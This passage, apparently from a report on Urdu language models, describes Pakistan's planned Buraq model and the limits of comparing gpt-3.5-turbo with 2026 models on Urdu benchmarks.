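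Pakistan's government wants its own model for control over data as well as accuracy. In October 2026, the country's IT minister told a summit in Seoul that Pakistan was building Buraq, a large language model trained on Urdu and regional languages, according to The Express Tribune's *'Urdu AI model Buraq to keep data at home'* (2026). The government also plans to buy computing capacity so that Pakistani data stays in the country. The newspaper gave no size, release date or test results for the model.

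*Pakistan Says It Has Built Its Own AI Model* (Faisal, 2026) reported in December that the IT ministry's yearbook for 2024–25 described a language model as already developed. The yearbook did not name the model or list its languages, so it's unclear whether this was an early version of Buraq or a separate project.

### Comparing 2023 with 2026

None of these studies tested both gpt-3.5-turbo and 2026 models, so there is no single measure of how much models have improved at Urdu. OpenAI's shutdown date for gpt-3.5-turbo has passed, so researchers probably can't add it to a new test.

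BLOOMZ-3B appears in both the old and the new results, which allows a weak comparison between them. In the study by Tahir and colleagues, gpt-3.5-turbo did better than BLOOMZ-3B on most tasks. On the 2026 exam, BLOOMZ-3B scored 28.7% with English instructions, little better than guessing. GPT-3.5 would probably have scored higher, but its score could have been anywhere from slightly to well above guessing.

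Researchers could still make a better comparison by running current models on the public datasets that Tahir and colleagues used, since the scores for gpt-3.5-turbo are published. They would have to use the same prompts and clean up the replies in the same way, or some of the apparent progress in Urdu would come from better formatting. They would also have to allow for the chance that the newer models' training data included the test items.
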